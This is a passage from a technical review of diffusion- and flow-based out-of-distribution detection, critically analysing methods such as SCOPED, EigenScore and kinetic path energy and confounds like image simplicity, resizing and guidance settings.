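where $\Delta\varepsilon_t$ is the change in the prediction from one step to the next, and the norm adds up cubes instead of squares. They present the second term as a measure of the path's curvature. But the sum is inside the norm, so with equally spaced steps the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving only the last prediction minus the first, divided by $\Delta t$. A path that swerved and came back would score the same as one that changed steadily. The first term has a similar property, since movements in opposite directions cancel, which makes it closer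 to a net displacement than to a length.

The method needs no labelled outliers. It fits a density to the scores of normal validation images and treats images with low density as abnormal. It uses one model for colour images, trained on PathMNIST, a large collection of tissue images, and another for greyscale images, trained on TissueMNIST. Over six datasets, these two models averaged 0.833 at spotting held-out classes within a dataset, such as diseased cases among healthy ones, and 0.937 at spotting images from other datasets. Retraining for each dataset lowered the average on the first, finer distinction to 0.778 but raised it on the second, coarser one to 0.983.

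For one of the fine distinctions, among images of blood cells, a model trained on blood cells scored 0.886 and the PathMNIST model scored 0.896. The gap is small and could be chance. Training set size could also explain it, because PathMNIST supplied about 90,000 images, and models trained on fewer than 10,000 blood-cell images did worse than the PathMNIST model. An ImageNet model scored only 0.597, and a model trained on a mixture of all the colour medical datasets scored 0.775. The test can work with a network that doesn't represent blood cells, but the network has to be trained on a suitable domain, which makes it less likely that one general model could serve for everything.

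### Molecules

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on 10,510 structures of proteins with small molecules bound to them. They held out seven whole protein families as out-of-distribution examples. For each structure, they computed the log-likelihood and 18 path statistics, including tortuosity (the path's length compared with the direct route), acceleration, the total work along the path, and how abruptly the velocity differs between nearby points.

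They expect familiar structures to take short, direct paths and unfamiliar ones to take winding paths. The two-direction Gaussian shows that this isn't always true, but it may be roughly true for their data, where tortuosity was among the more useful of the 19 statistics, though log-likelihood was the most useful.

Unlike the image detectors, this one needs labelled outliers. The diffusion model trains without labels, and the paper calls the whole framework unsupervised, but the classifier fits one density to the statistics of normal structures and another to those of known outliers, then scores a new structure by the ratio of the two. Part of each held-out family is used to fit the outlier density, and the rest is used for testing. The AUROC ranged from 0.639 for transporter proteins to 0.963 for HIV proteases. These figures measure how well the classifier recognises new members of a family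 after seeing other members. Performance on an unknown kind of outlier could be lower.

The labels also affect the paper's main success. Carbonic anhydrases, a family with simple structures, had log-likelihoods that looked even more normal than those of the training set, but the full set of statistics detected the family with an AUROC of 0.951. The path statistics therefore clearly contain information that the likelihood lacks. But the classifier was trained on examples of carbonic anhydrases, so we don't know whether a density fitted only to normal structures would have flagged them.

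The same difference complicates the comparison with simpler detectors. Graber and colleagues fitted five standard anomaly detectors to the normal structures alone, using the internal features of a separate network trained to predict how tightly molecules bind. The best of the five for each dataset scored lower than the path classifier on six of the eight datasets. It scored higher on urokinase-type plasminogen activators (0.928 against 0.888) and transporter proteins (0.919 against 0.639), although the path classifier was trained on labelled examples of both.

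## Local curvature, denoising uncertainty and path energy

SCOPED and EigenScore, both from 2025, measure how the network's output changes when the image changes slightly, without following a path. Kinetic path energy, from 2026, is measured along a path, but the path runs from noise to an image that the model is generating. There is an argument for why each of the three should be related to how familiar or rare an image is, and simple Gaussian examples show the limits of each argument.

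### Squared score over curvature

Let $s(x)$ be the score of images at some noise level. Its Jacobian is the table of its derivatives with respect to every pixel value, and the trace is the sum of the table's diagonal entries. Barkley defines

$$T(x) = \frac{\|s(x)\|^2}{\kappa(x)}, \qquad \kappa(x) = -\operatorname{tr}\nabla s(x).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the curvature of the log-density, which is large where the density falls off sharply in many directions. It does not measure how much an ODE path bends.

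The ratio comes from the standard identity that the average of $\|s\|^2$ equals the average of $\kappa$ over samples from the distribution itself. An ordinary sample should therefore have a ratio near 1 if single samples behave like the average.

That proviso rests on the idea of a typical set, the set of outcomes whose negative log-probability is close to its average, the entropy. Almost every long series of independent draws is typical, even though the single most probable series usually isn't. SCOPED applies this idea to one image, treating its pixels as the draws. Pixels in real images depend on each other, so the guarantee for independent draws doesn't automatically hold.

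In a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ directions, the score is $-x/\sigma^2$ and the curvature is $d/\sigma^2$, which gives

$$T(x) = \frac{\|x\|^2}{d\sigma^2}.$$

As before, nearly all samples lie at a distance close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the mean, so their ratios are close to 1. SCOPED would flag the plain grey image at the mean, whose ratio is 0, but a detector that flags low likelihood would not.

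### Which images pass

This ratio depends on the image only through its distance from the mean, so any image at the right distance passes. A uniform picture with every pixel one standard deviation above the mean has a ratio of exactly 1, and so does a checkerboard whose pixels alternate between one standard deviation above and one below. Passing both images is correct for this prior, because its density is the same everywhere at that distance.

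It stops being the right answer when the prior varies more in some directions than in others, as real images do. If direction $i$ has standard deviation $s_i$ and the image lies $u_i$ standard deviations from the mean in that direction, then

$$T = \frac{\sum_i u_i^2/s_i^2}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}.$$

This is an average of the squared deviations that gives the narrow directions the most weight. Suppose half of 3,072 directions have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half 0.1. The model would practically never generate an image that is ordinary in the narrow directions but two standard deviations out in every broad one. Yet that image's ratio is 1.03, which is within the normal range, since ordinary samples vary around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

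When the added noise is increased to variance 1, the narrow directions lose most of their extra weight and this image's ratio rises to about 1.5, which distinguishes it from ordinary samples, whose ratios stay within a few hundredths of 1. As with partial re-noising, testing the broad layout takes more noise than testing fine detail.

### Computing SCOPED

Computing the trace exactly for a 32 × 32 colour image would take 3,072 derivatives. SCOPED uses Hutchinson's estimator instead. It draws a random vector $v$, for example with entries of +1 and −1, and computes $v^\top J v$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. The average over many vectors approaches the trace, because the products of different entries of $v$ average to zero. A single Jacobian-vector product gives $Jv$ without computing the full Jacobian, and takes about as much compute as one more network evaluation. Barkley finds that one random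 vector is often enough.

For photographs, the method computes $T$ at steps 1 and 300 of the noise schedule. Barkley chose these steps from a curve showing how quickly CIFAR-10 images lose signal as noise is added. About 95% of the signal remains at step 300. At each step, the method fits a kernel density estimate to the reference images' values of $T$ and computes the negative log of that density for the test image. The test image's score is the larger of the two results.

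The total is two network evaluations and two Jacobian-vector products, or roughly four evaluations, compared with ten for DiffPath. This reduction is smaller than the order of magnitude that Barkley claims over earlier methods in general. The two steps can also run in parallel, whereas DiffPath's steps must run in sequence.

### Results and their sensitivity

Barkley used the same face-trained network as DiffPath for every pair of datasets. Over nine pairs, SCOPED averaged an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.918 for DiffPath and 0.928 for MSMA. It did well with SVHN as the reference set, scoring 0.971 against CIFAR-10 and 0.996 against CelebA. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 it scored 0.477, slightly worse than guessing.

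The results vary widely with the noise level, which the averages do not show. The table gives the AUROC for a single step, with CIFAR-10 as the reference set in the middle three columns.

| Step | Against SVHN | Against CelebA | Against CIFAR-100 | Average, nine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.885 | 0.768 | 0.799 |
| 100 | 0.912 | 0.365 | 0.545 | 0.780 |
| 200 | 0.964 | 0.280 | 0.756 | 0.850 |
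| 300 | 0.774 | 0.867 | 0.460 | 0.884 |
| 400 | 0.783 | 0.859 | 0.463 | 0.868 |
| 500 | 0.859 | 0.651 | 0.485 | 0.827 |

Between steps 200 and 300, the result on CelebA goes from strongly wrong to mostly right, while the other two CIFAR-10 results get much worse. Picking the best step for each pair in hindsight would raise the overall average to 0.944, but this isn't possible when testing an unknown image. Any of steps 1 to 5 averages between 0.878 and 0.897 when combined with step 300, but only about 0.78 when combined with step 100. Barkley's description of the method as robust to the choice of steps therefore holds only for the early step.

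The method also multiplies $T$ by a sign, which is positive if the entries of the score add up to a positive number and negative otherwise. The sign adds separate information, roughly whether the network would make the image brighter or darker overall. In the Gaussian example, it separates an image from its negative, which the ratio alone can't do. Barkley says the sign fixes an ambiguity that arises because squaring the score discards its direction, but the ratio has a definite value without the sign.

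Including the sign changes some results greatly but has little effect on the average. At the default steps, removing it lowers the score for CelebA against CIFAR-10 from 0.924 to 0.602, raises the score for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.468 to 0.863, and lowers the average from 0.892 to 0.870. The near-chance result on CIFAR-100 is therefore not a fixed limit of the curvature ratio, and the good result on faces depends partly on the sign.

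The theory fits the method's other application better. Barkley trained diffusion models on records of simulated robots, which contained what the robot sensed, what it did, what happened next and its reward. For a humanoid robot, the ratio was near 1 on records like the training data, and higher and more scattered on records from another task. The AUROC was 1.000 in all ten comparisons of this kind. In four of them, both sets of records came from the same task, and the robots' controllers differed only in the random seed used in training. A perfect AUROC can therefore reflect a consistent difference that few people would care about, so a high OOD score may not mean that the model couldn't have produced something similar.

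### How many clean images fit the noised one

Many different clean images could have produced the same noisy image. In *EigenScore*, Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure how much those candidates differ, and expect them to differ more when the image is unfamiliar to the model.

Their convention leaves the image at full strength and adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If $D$ is an ideal denoiser, which returns the average of all the candidates, then the covariance of the candidates is

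$$\operatorname{Cov}[x \mid x_t] = \sigma^2\,\nabla D(x_t).$$

This is the posterior covariance. Its leading eigenvector is the direction in which the candidates vary most, for instance between an open and a closed mouth, and the leading eigenvalue is their variance in that direction. The eigenvalues sum to $\sigma^2(d - \sigma^2\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is SCOPED's curvature at the same noise level. The two methods therefore use the same derivatives, but EigenScore keeps only the few largest eigenvalues.

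It finds them without computing the Jacobian:

1. Add noise to the image and choose three random directions.
2. For each direction $v$, denoise $x_t + cv$ and $x_t - cv$ for a small $c$, and take the difference divided by $2c$.
3. Make the three results perpendicular to each other and of length one, and use them as the new directions.
4. Repeat a few times. Each eigenvalue is then $\sigma^2$ times the length of the result in step 2.

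The method adds up the three eigenvalues and combines the sums over 20 noise draws. It turns the total at each noise level into a z-score using the model's training images, then adds up the z-scores. With five noise levels, this takes 600 network evaluations for every repetition of steps 2 and 3. Much of this computation seems unnecessary, since using five draws instead of 20 lowered the average AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.832, and using one eigenvalue instead of three raised it to 0.840.

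### Must outsiders have larger errors?

Shoushtari and colleagues support the method with a proposition about two distributions, $p$ and $q$, each with its own ideal denoiser. It expresses their KL divergence through the denoisers' mean squared errors:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \int \big[\mathrm{MSE}(D_q) - \mathrm{MSE}(D_p)\big]\,\sigma_t^{-3}\,dt .$$

Both errors are averages over images from $p$, so the proposition compares two denoisers on the same data and shows that the one built for that data has the smaller average error. The paper concludes from this that a single denoiser makes larger errors on images from outside its data distribution than on its own data. But the proposition doesn't compare one denoiser's errors on two kinds of data, which is the comparison a detector relies on.

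The conclusion fails in a one-pixel example. Suppose the model's data have mean 0 and variance 1, the outsiders have mean 0 and variance 0.01, and the noise has variance 1. The model's ideal denoiser then halves every noised value.

| Denoiser | Data | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's | Model's own | 0.50 |
| Model's | Outsiders | 0.25 |
| Outsiders' | Outsiders | 0.01 |

The model's denoiser does far worse on the outsiders than the outsiders' own denoiser, as the proposition requires. Yet its error on them is only half its error on its own data, because the outsiders lie close to the mean, where halving the value adds little error. Images of house numbers probably behave this way for a model of varied photographs. *DUO*, by Javid and colleagues, makes the same general point about one-step errors.

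The next step of the argument, from errors to uncertainty, also fails in this example. The average error equals the average posterior variance for the model's own data, but not for the outsiders, whose error is 0.25 while their posterior variance is 0.5. Because the posterior variance is 0.5 for every input, EigenScore would give every image the same score in this model, and its AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

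Posterior variance depends on the input when the prior has clusters, but not always in the way a detector needs. Suppose the prior has narrow clusters at +1 and −1, as before, and the noise has variance 0.01. An input of 0 then has about 200 times the average posterior variance of a typical sample, because the noised value could have come from either cluster. An input of 0.3, which the model would also practically never generate, has ordinary posterior variance in about 99% of noise draws, because the denoiser assigns nearly all the probability to the cluster at +1. Partial re-noising easily catches this input. EigenScore detects images with unusually high posterior variance, so it can miss images that are far from anything the model generates.

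Shoushtari and colleagues also argue that heavy noise makes the eigenvalues less useful because they all approach the noise variance, which would flatten any differences. This is wrong for the Gaussian example, where the posterior variance is $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$ and approaches 1 as the noise grows. The practical advice is still sound, because under heavy enough noise the candidates are the whole prior, whatever the image was. In their experiments, the leading eigenvalue did become less informative as the noise rose, and the second and third did so faster.

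### What EigenScore's experiments show

The detector of Shoushtari and colleagues can be useful even though the argument for it is flawed. They trained a separate model on each of four datasets, with all images at 32 × 32 pixels, and reported an average AUROC of 0.869 over 12 pairs of datasets. In their re-runs of other detectors, the re-noising detector of Graham and colleagues averaged 0.817 and DiffPath averaged 0.784.

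The headline figures come from settings tuned on examples of the outsiders. For each pair of datasets, the noise levels and the way of combining the draws were chosen using 500 normal images and 500 outsiders, then tested on other images from the same two datasets. The choices varied a lot. CIFAR-10 against CelebA used only step 100, while CIFAR-100 against CelebA used steps 450 and 500. Someone testing one photograph can't tune the method this way, so the results with fixed settings are the relevant ones.

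| Trained on, against | Tuned to the pair | Fixed settings | Fixed settings, roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.884 | 0.869 | 0.635 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.825 | 0.778 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.885 | 0.866 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.683 | 0.648 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100, CelebA | 0.700 | 0.448 | 0.943 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.893 |
| All 12 pairs | 0.869 | 0.834 | |

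Without tuning, the score barely outperforms the re-noising detector. On CIFAR-100 against CelebA, it does worse than chance, so out-of-distribution images do not always have the larger eigenvalues, even in practice.

The score of 0.869 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is well above DiffPath's earlier score of about 0.6 and the re-noising detector's 0.618 in the new re-run. With 500 test images of each kind, the sampling error on 0.869 is only about 0.01, too small to explain the gap. The reverse direction is much weaker, at 0.635, perhaps because a model trained on a hundred categories usually fits images from ten more as well.

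The swapped column is evidence that training matters. If the eigenvalues depended only on the image, as they might if they measured its complexity, exchanging the roles of two datasets would turn an AUROC of 0.869 into roughly 0.131, and the two would sum to about 1. In every row, the two fixed-setting AUROCs sum to well over 1. So images tend to get lower scores from a model trained on them than from another model, even allowing for some images being uncertain for every model. DiffPath's results with one shared network could not show this. The evidence covers only training data and does not extend to the model's samples.

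Keeping the leading eigenvalues also seems to help. With the same fixed settings, plain denoising error averaged 0.652, against 0.834 for EigenScore. The counterexample shows that the eigenvalues aren't always larger for out-of-distribution images, but for these datasets they usually are.

The comparisons with other methods need some care because re-runs of the same detector give different scores. DiffPath scored 0.328 here on SVHN against CelebA, whereas Heng and colleagues had reported 0.979 using a face model. The re-noising detector scored 0.944 here on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. This is close to the original 0.979 and far from the 0.390 that Heng and colleagues obtained, which adds some evidence that their re-run differed in some way. SCOPED's published comparison uses their 0.390.

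### Kinetic path energy

The third statistic comes from flow-matching models, the type that *Flow Mismatching* uses to find defects. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Kinetic Energy Perspective of Flow Matching*, define the kinetic path energy of a generated image as

$$E = \tfrac12\int_0^1 \|v(x_u, u)\|^2\,du ,$$

where $u$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the image) and $v$ is the network's velocity. Sampling computes these velocities anyway, so adding up their squares costs almost nothing. The order in which the statistic ranks images is also stable. Li and colleagues generated images from 200 fixed starting noises with two solvers and 50 to 200 steps, and the rankings correlated at 0.992 or higher.

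For a Gaussian prior, the energy again measures distance from the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, an image at distance $r$ has an energy of $0.93\,r^2$. High energy corresponds to low density, but the plain grey image has the lowest energy, so low energy can't be a sign that the model often generates an image.

To test the link with rarity, Li and colleagues generated 2,000 images with a CIFAR-10 model and measured how closely training images surround each one. They described every image by 22 simple features, such as colour statistics, textures and edge density, and compressed these to two numbers. They then measured each image's local support from the distances to its 50 nearest training images. Energy and local support had a Spearman correlation of −0.65, where −1 would mean opposite rankings. When they paired images from the fifth with the most energy with images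 from the fifth with the least, the high-energy image had sparser surroundings in about 96% of pairs.

On ImageNet the same measure gave only −0.38, but the figure depends heavily on how one describes the images. Using all 22 features without compression gave −0.67, and using features from an autoencoder gave up to −0.74. The direction is consistent, but the strength of the association varies too much to give a single figure.

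Contrast might explain part of the link between high path energy and having few close neighbours. On a straight path from noise $\varepsilon$ to an image $x$, the energy is $\tfrac12\|x-\varepsilon\|^2$, which is larger for images with strong lights and darks than for greyish ones. Images with extreme contrast may also have few close neighbours. Comparing images of equal contrast would show whether energy carries information beyond contrast.

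Li and colleagues also prove a theorem linking energy to density for the exact empirical flow, the velocity that fits a finite training set perfectly. Where one training image accounts for most of the probability, the squared speed lies between ½ and 12 times the negative log-density, up to an additive constant. For a path heading from noise $\varepsilon$ to training image $x_i$, the squared speed is about $\|x_i - \varepsilon\|^2$, while the negative log-density varies only with $\|\varepsilon\|^2$. The constant therefore absorbs the differences between training images, so the theorem gives little support to the observed link between energy and rare images.

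Images that are rare in this sense can still be good. On ImageNet, the high-energy third of the samples matched their intended class better than the low-energy third, according to CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture fits a text. At a guidance scale of 1.5, the median score was 25.1 for the high-energy third and 23.5 for the low-energy third.

### High energy and copying

High energy can also accompany the opposite of novelty. The exact empirical flow has the formula

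$$u^*(x,u) = \sum_i \lambda_i(x,u)\,\frac{x_i - x}{1-u},$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1 and favour the training images that best explain the current point. Near the end of the path, $1-u$ approaches zero. A path that stayed away from every training image while one of them took nearly all the weight would need unlimited speed and energy. To match the training set exactly, the flow has to end on a training image.

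Li and colleagues ran this flow on three artificial two-dimensional datasets. Its squared speed peaked at 1.3 to 3.9 times that of a trained network, with the spikes in the second half of the path. Its total energy was 30% to 50% higher than the network's.

For photographs, they approached the exact flow by training a network on only 1,024 CelebA faces for two million steps. They counted a generated face as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Image quality stopped improving after about 10,000 steps. Memorisation then climbed steeply to 98%, and the average energy kept rising with it. The 98% figure comes from this experiment, although the paper's introduction attributes it to the exact formula.

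High energy can therefore mean that the model has produced an image far from most of its training images, or that it has copied one of them. The second finding compares averages between stages of training, so it doesn't show that copies have the highest energy among a single model's samples. Testing this would require comparing the energies of copied and new images from the same checkpoint.

The timing of the energy seems to matter more than the total. In a further experiment on small greyscale faces, Li and colleagues rescaled the velocity during sampling. Speeding up the early part of the path raised the energy but left memorisation at about 37%. Slowing the late part lowered memorisation to 30%. Stronger damping lowered it to 19% but also ruined the images, so that figure is hard to interpret. Combining a slight early boost with slight late damping reduced memorisation to 31% and improved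 image quality a little.

All of these energies come from images that the model generated from its own noise, so the correlations describe differences among samples from the prior. To use the statistic on a photograph, someone would have to invert the photograph and then measure the energy of the resulting path. Exact inversion of a generated image would give back its original path and energy. A photograph has no original path, and these experiments don't show whether its energy would be high, low or ordinary.

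## What else moves the scores

Images of house numbers can pass as CIFAR-10 photographs when a re-noising test scores pixel error, probably because the images are simple. Resizing, compression, the autoencoder, the number of steps and the prompt can also change a score, and each can make an unrepresented image pass or a represented one fail.

### Simple images

The problem predates diffusion detectors. Nalisnick and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that generative models can give a higher likelihood (probability density) to images from outside their training distribution than to images from inside it. Heng and colleagues found the same in diffusion models. Likelihood separated SVHN house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of only 0.091 when the model was trained on CIFAR-10, but 0.990 when it was trained on SVHN. A detector that rated plainer pictures as more likely would produce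 both results, so the 0.990 is poor evidence that likelihood detects out-of-distribution images. Testing a pair of datasets in both directions exposes this kind of bias.

One remedy is to correct the likelihood for the picture's complexity, measured by its file size after ordinary image compression. The table shows the AUROC before and after this correction, from the same experiments.

| Trained on, against | Likelihood | Corrected for complexity |
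|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.091 | 0.921 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.105 | 0.972 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.080 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 0.999 | 0.028 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.814 | 0.485 |
| All 12 pairs | 0.689 | 0.451 |

In the first four rows, the two scores add up to nearly 1, as they would if the correction simply reversed the ranking. The correction seems to subtract too much, which replaces a preference for simple images with one for complex images.

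Simplicity also affects the scores of images that the model itself generates. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, a 2025 paper, ranked 12,000 samples from an ImageNet diffusion model by the model's own likelihood. The highest-ranked samples were mostly simple pictures with clean backgrounds. The 10,000 most likely samples did no better than a random selection on any of three quality measures. A busy picture can therefore have a low likelihood even when the model generated it.

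Trajectory statistics have a similar weakness. Shoushtari and colleagues found that the size of the noise prediction and its change along the path tend to be smaller for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs. A detector that flagged only large values would miss the house numbers. DiffPath avoids this because its fitted density also flags unusually small values, so it may also flag a plain sky that the model generates fairly often.

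To check whether simplicity helped a test image pass, one can save it and the reference images at the same dimensions and JPEG quality, then compare it only with references of similar file size. If it looked normal among all the references but looks abnormal among these, its simplicity helped. File size misses some kinds of complexity, so it also helps to test a few plain pictures that the model would not be expected to generate.

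### High density and low probability

A high density doesn't mean that the model often generates an image. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, illustrate this with two clusters in three dimensions. One is like a sheet of paper, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny $\varepsilon$ in the third. The other is like a wire, with $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two, and it holds only a fraction $\delta$ of the probability. The centre of the wire has the higher density whenever

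$$\varepsilon < \sigma\delta .$$

Suppose $\sigma = 1$, $\delta$ is one in a million and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion. The density at the centre of the wire is a thousand times higher than at the centre of the sheet, but only one sample in a million lands on the wire. About 0.5% of all samples fall within 0.1 of the sheet's centre, compared with about 8 in 100 million for the wire's. Whether an image is represented depends on the probability of a region, which density alone does not determine.

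The local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the number of directions in which one can move from a point and stay where the density is high. It is two on the sheet and one on the wire. Simple images have a low LID because there are few ways to vary them and keep them simple. This also explains why the failure occurs only when the outside images are simpler than the training images. If the outside images had more dimensions, a high density around them would give them a high total probability, and the model would generate them.

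Kamkari and colleagues therefore treat an image as normal only if both its likelihood and its LID are high. One way to estimate the LID with a diffusion model is to make many slightly noisy copies of the image and compute the model's score for each. These scores point back toward the sheet or wire, so the number of independent directions among them is the number of directions that lead off it. Subtracting this from the number of pixel values gives the LID. The estimate needs at least as many noisy copies as there are directions leading off the sheet or wire, which can mean thousands even for a 32 × 32 image.

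Using the model's own samples as the reference set does not solve the problem if the detector flags only low likelihoods. Kamkari and colleagues trained a normalizing flow, an invertible network that gives exact densities, on Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures. The flow gave its own samples notably lower likelihoods than MNIST's handwritten digits.

The geometry explains how high density and low probability can coexist, but not why real simple images have high density. Earlier work on flows attributed this to their convolutional layers, which respond mainly to local features and correlations between neighbouring pixels. A 2026 paper, *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, suggests that convolution is not the only cause. Five kinds of model, including a diffusion model, all assigned higher density to simpler CIFAR-10 test images. Three of them still did so after being retrained on the tenth of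 the training images with the lowest density. Two still did so after training on a single complex image, and one of these, iGPT, is a transformer without convolutional layers. The diffusion model was not retrained, so the evidence for diffusion is weaker.

### Typical sets and estimation errors

Another explanation uses typical sets, the idea behind SCOPED. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, start from the observation that a model's typical set may differ from its region of highest density. On this view, even under a perfect model of CIFAR-10, house numbers could have a high density and still lie outside the typical set.

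Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. In a long row of coin flips with a 75% chance of heads, the all-heads row is the most probable, but it isn't typical. Replacing one typical row with the all-heads row gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability. The all-heads row now counts as normal and the row it replaced counts as abnormal, so small size and high probability don't single out the typical set.

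They blame estimation error instead, and show that a small error is enough. Suppose the true distribution gives equal probability to a million images. If a model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 images outside that set, each of those becomes slightly more probable than each real image. But the average log-likelihood of the real images falls by only 0.01, so neither the samples nor the held-out likelihood would look much worse.

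This dispute is about the data distribution. It matters less for a test of representation, which concerns the model's own prior, including its errors. If the model gives images of house numbers a high density but almost never generates them, it doesn't represent them, whichever side is right.

### Resizing and compression

Two images can also get different scores because of differences in file processing. DiffPath guards against this by shrinking the larger images to 32 × 32 pixels, then enlarging both sets to the model's 64 × 64. Otherwise, the blur from enlargement would distinguish the smaller images. Heng and colleagues measured the effect by comparing this procedure with resizing every image directly to 64 × 64.

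| Reference, against | Unequal resizing | Equal resizing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10, Textures (photographs of textures) | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 1.00 | 0.964 |
| All 12 pairs | 0.942 | 0.850 |

In the first row, resizing accounted for all of the apparent success. A test of one photograph can easily go wrong in the same way, because the photograph has usually passed through a camera and some editing software, while the model's samples come straight from the decoder at their original size. Putting the samples through the same resizing as the photograph corrects for this. Resizing a few samples in different ways shows how far such processing moves their scores.

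None of the works named here measures how JPEG compression affects these tests, but the size of JPEG errors gives a rough idea of when it might matter. A fairly good JPEG might have a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels, which means a typical pixel error of 1.8% of the full range, or 0.036 on a scale from −1 to 1. Noise with a variance of 0.1 is about nine times larger than this error and should mostly hide it, but noise with a variance of 0.0001 is less than a third as large as the error. Compression is therefore most likely to affect statistics computed at very low noise, although a network might still detect JPEG's blocky patterns under stronger noise because they are so regular.

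A PNG file can contain JPEG compression damage, because converting a JPEG to the lossless PNG format preserves it. The control is to save the reference samples as JPEGs of about the same quality as the test image, then reload and score them. The test image can also be compressed again at several qualities. If its score changes a lot, the original result may reflect the file's compression history.

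### Losses in the autoencoder

In a latent model, an image can fail because the autoencoder has damaged it before any noise is added. The damage probably varies with content. *CAT* (2025) adjusts the amount of compression for each image by having a language model rate the image's complexity from a text description, counting faces and text as complex. On photographs from the COCO collection, this rating tracked the greatest acceptable compression better than existing measures. An autoencoder that compresses every image equally, like SDXL's, is therefore likely to lose more from a street full of signs than from a beach.

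The autoencoder can also make an image pass when the diffusion model doesn't represent it. If the autoencoder compresses a page of garbled letters into almost the same array as a page of real text, neither the diffusion model nor any statistic computed from its path can distinguish the two.

Encoding and decoding the image without adding noise shows how much the autoencoder alone changes it. If the distinctive feature is missing from the result, the test cannot show whether the diffusion model represents that feature. If the feature survives but the error is much larger than for the reference images, the autoencoder probably accounts for part of any poor reconstruction after re-noising.

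### Too few steps

The number of steps can greatly affect the scores. In the Gaussian example where the exact path is 19.0 times as long as the image's distance from the mean, Euler's method with steps of equal size in $\sigma$ gives a path 7.7 times that distance with ten steps and 16.1 times with fifty. An image inverted in fifty steps would therefore look very abnormal among references inverted in ten.

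If every image has the same number of steps, the error in this example multiplies all the lengths by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. In real models, the error varies between images. Staniszewski and colleagues found that DDIM inversion is least accurate in smooth regions, so step error can be mistaken for an effect of image simplicity.

The control is to double the number of steps for both the test image and the references. If the image's rank among the references changes substantially, its score depends on the solver as well as on the path.

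### Prompts and guidance

The test image and the references must be scored with the same prompt and guidance scale. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the caption shifts the mean of each by 0.1. For one typical sample for that caption, the table compares the path length under four settings with the usual length among references scored with the correct caption at $\omega = 1$.

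| Setting for the test image | Relative path length | Standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct caption, $\omega = 1$ | 1.00 | 0 |
| Empty prompt | 1.02 | 1.6 |
| Caption that shifts the mean the opposite way | 1.08 | 6 |
| Correct caption, $\omega = 7$ | 1.56 | 44 |

The same image is rare under the guided prior with $\omega = 7$ but still ordinary for its caption. Guidance in real models does more than shift the mean, so the figures only illustrate the danger of mixing settings.

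Strong guidance can also make inversion fail, even on the model's own images, as Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues found. A trajectory statistic computed with guidance therefore needs a baseline from inverting some of the model's own samples at the same guidance setting. If many of those samples fail to reconstruct, a failure on the test image is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

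In partial re-noising, a prompt can raise similarity by helping the model redraw the subject. The return curve at maximum noise measures how much similarity the caption produces without the image. Any similarity above that level at lower noise comes from what is left of the image. An empty prompt provides a further check. If an image returns with its caption but not with an empty prompt, the caption may be responsible.

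### Every statistic has a blind spot

Even with all these controls, no statistic can detect every kind of unrepresented image. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any one-number statistic that can give different images the same score, there is some other distribution whose images have exactly the same spread of scores as normal images. Nearly every statistic that summarises thousands of pixels in one number meets this condition.

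One can construct a distribution of outside images that the score cannot separate from normal ones by grouping all images by their score and, within each group, moving some of the probability from one set of images to another while keeping the group's total unchanged. The new distribution produces different images but the same proportion of every score. Any cut-off then flags equal shares of normal and outside images, so the AUROC is 0.5. The proof holds even if the statistic uses the true normal distribution, so a better model would not help.

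Their example takes two-pixel images drawn from a standard Gaussian and replaces each pair of values with two equal values at the same distance from the origin. Every image is then uniform, but the distribution of log-densities doesn't change. Path length and SCOPED's ratio depend only on this distance in this model, so they would miss the difference too.

Jaziri and colleagues extend the result to two outside distributions. They move the probability within each group in two different ways, which produces distributions that differ from the normal one and from each other but have the same scores. So a single number can't always identify the kind of shift, even when it detects one.

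DISC keeps many measurements, which shrinks the blind spot but does not remove it. The same construction works for a list of numbers, as long as different images can produce the same list. DISC's isolation forest then turns the list into one outlier score, and the original theorem applies to that score.

### Density depends on the representation

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, find a different problem, which affects tests based on density even when the model is perfect. They argue that an image shouldn't become abnormal because someone stores it in another form without losing information. Yet its density changes. If $z = f(x)$ is an invertible change of representation, then

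$$p_Z(z) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

Density rises where $f$ squeezes images together and falls where it spreads them apart.

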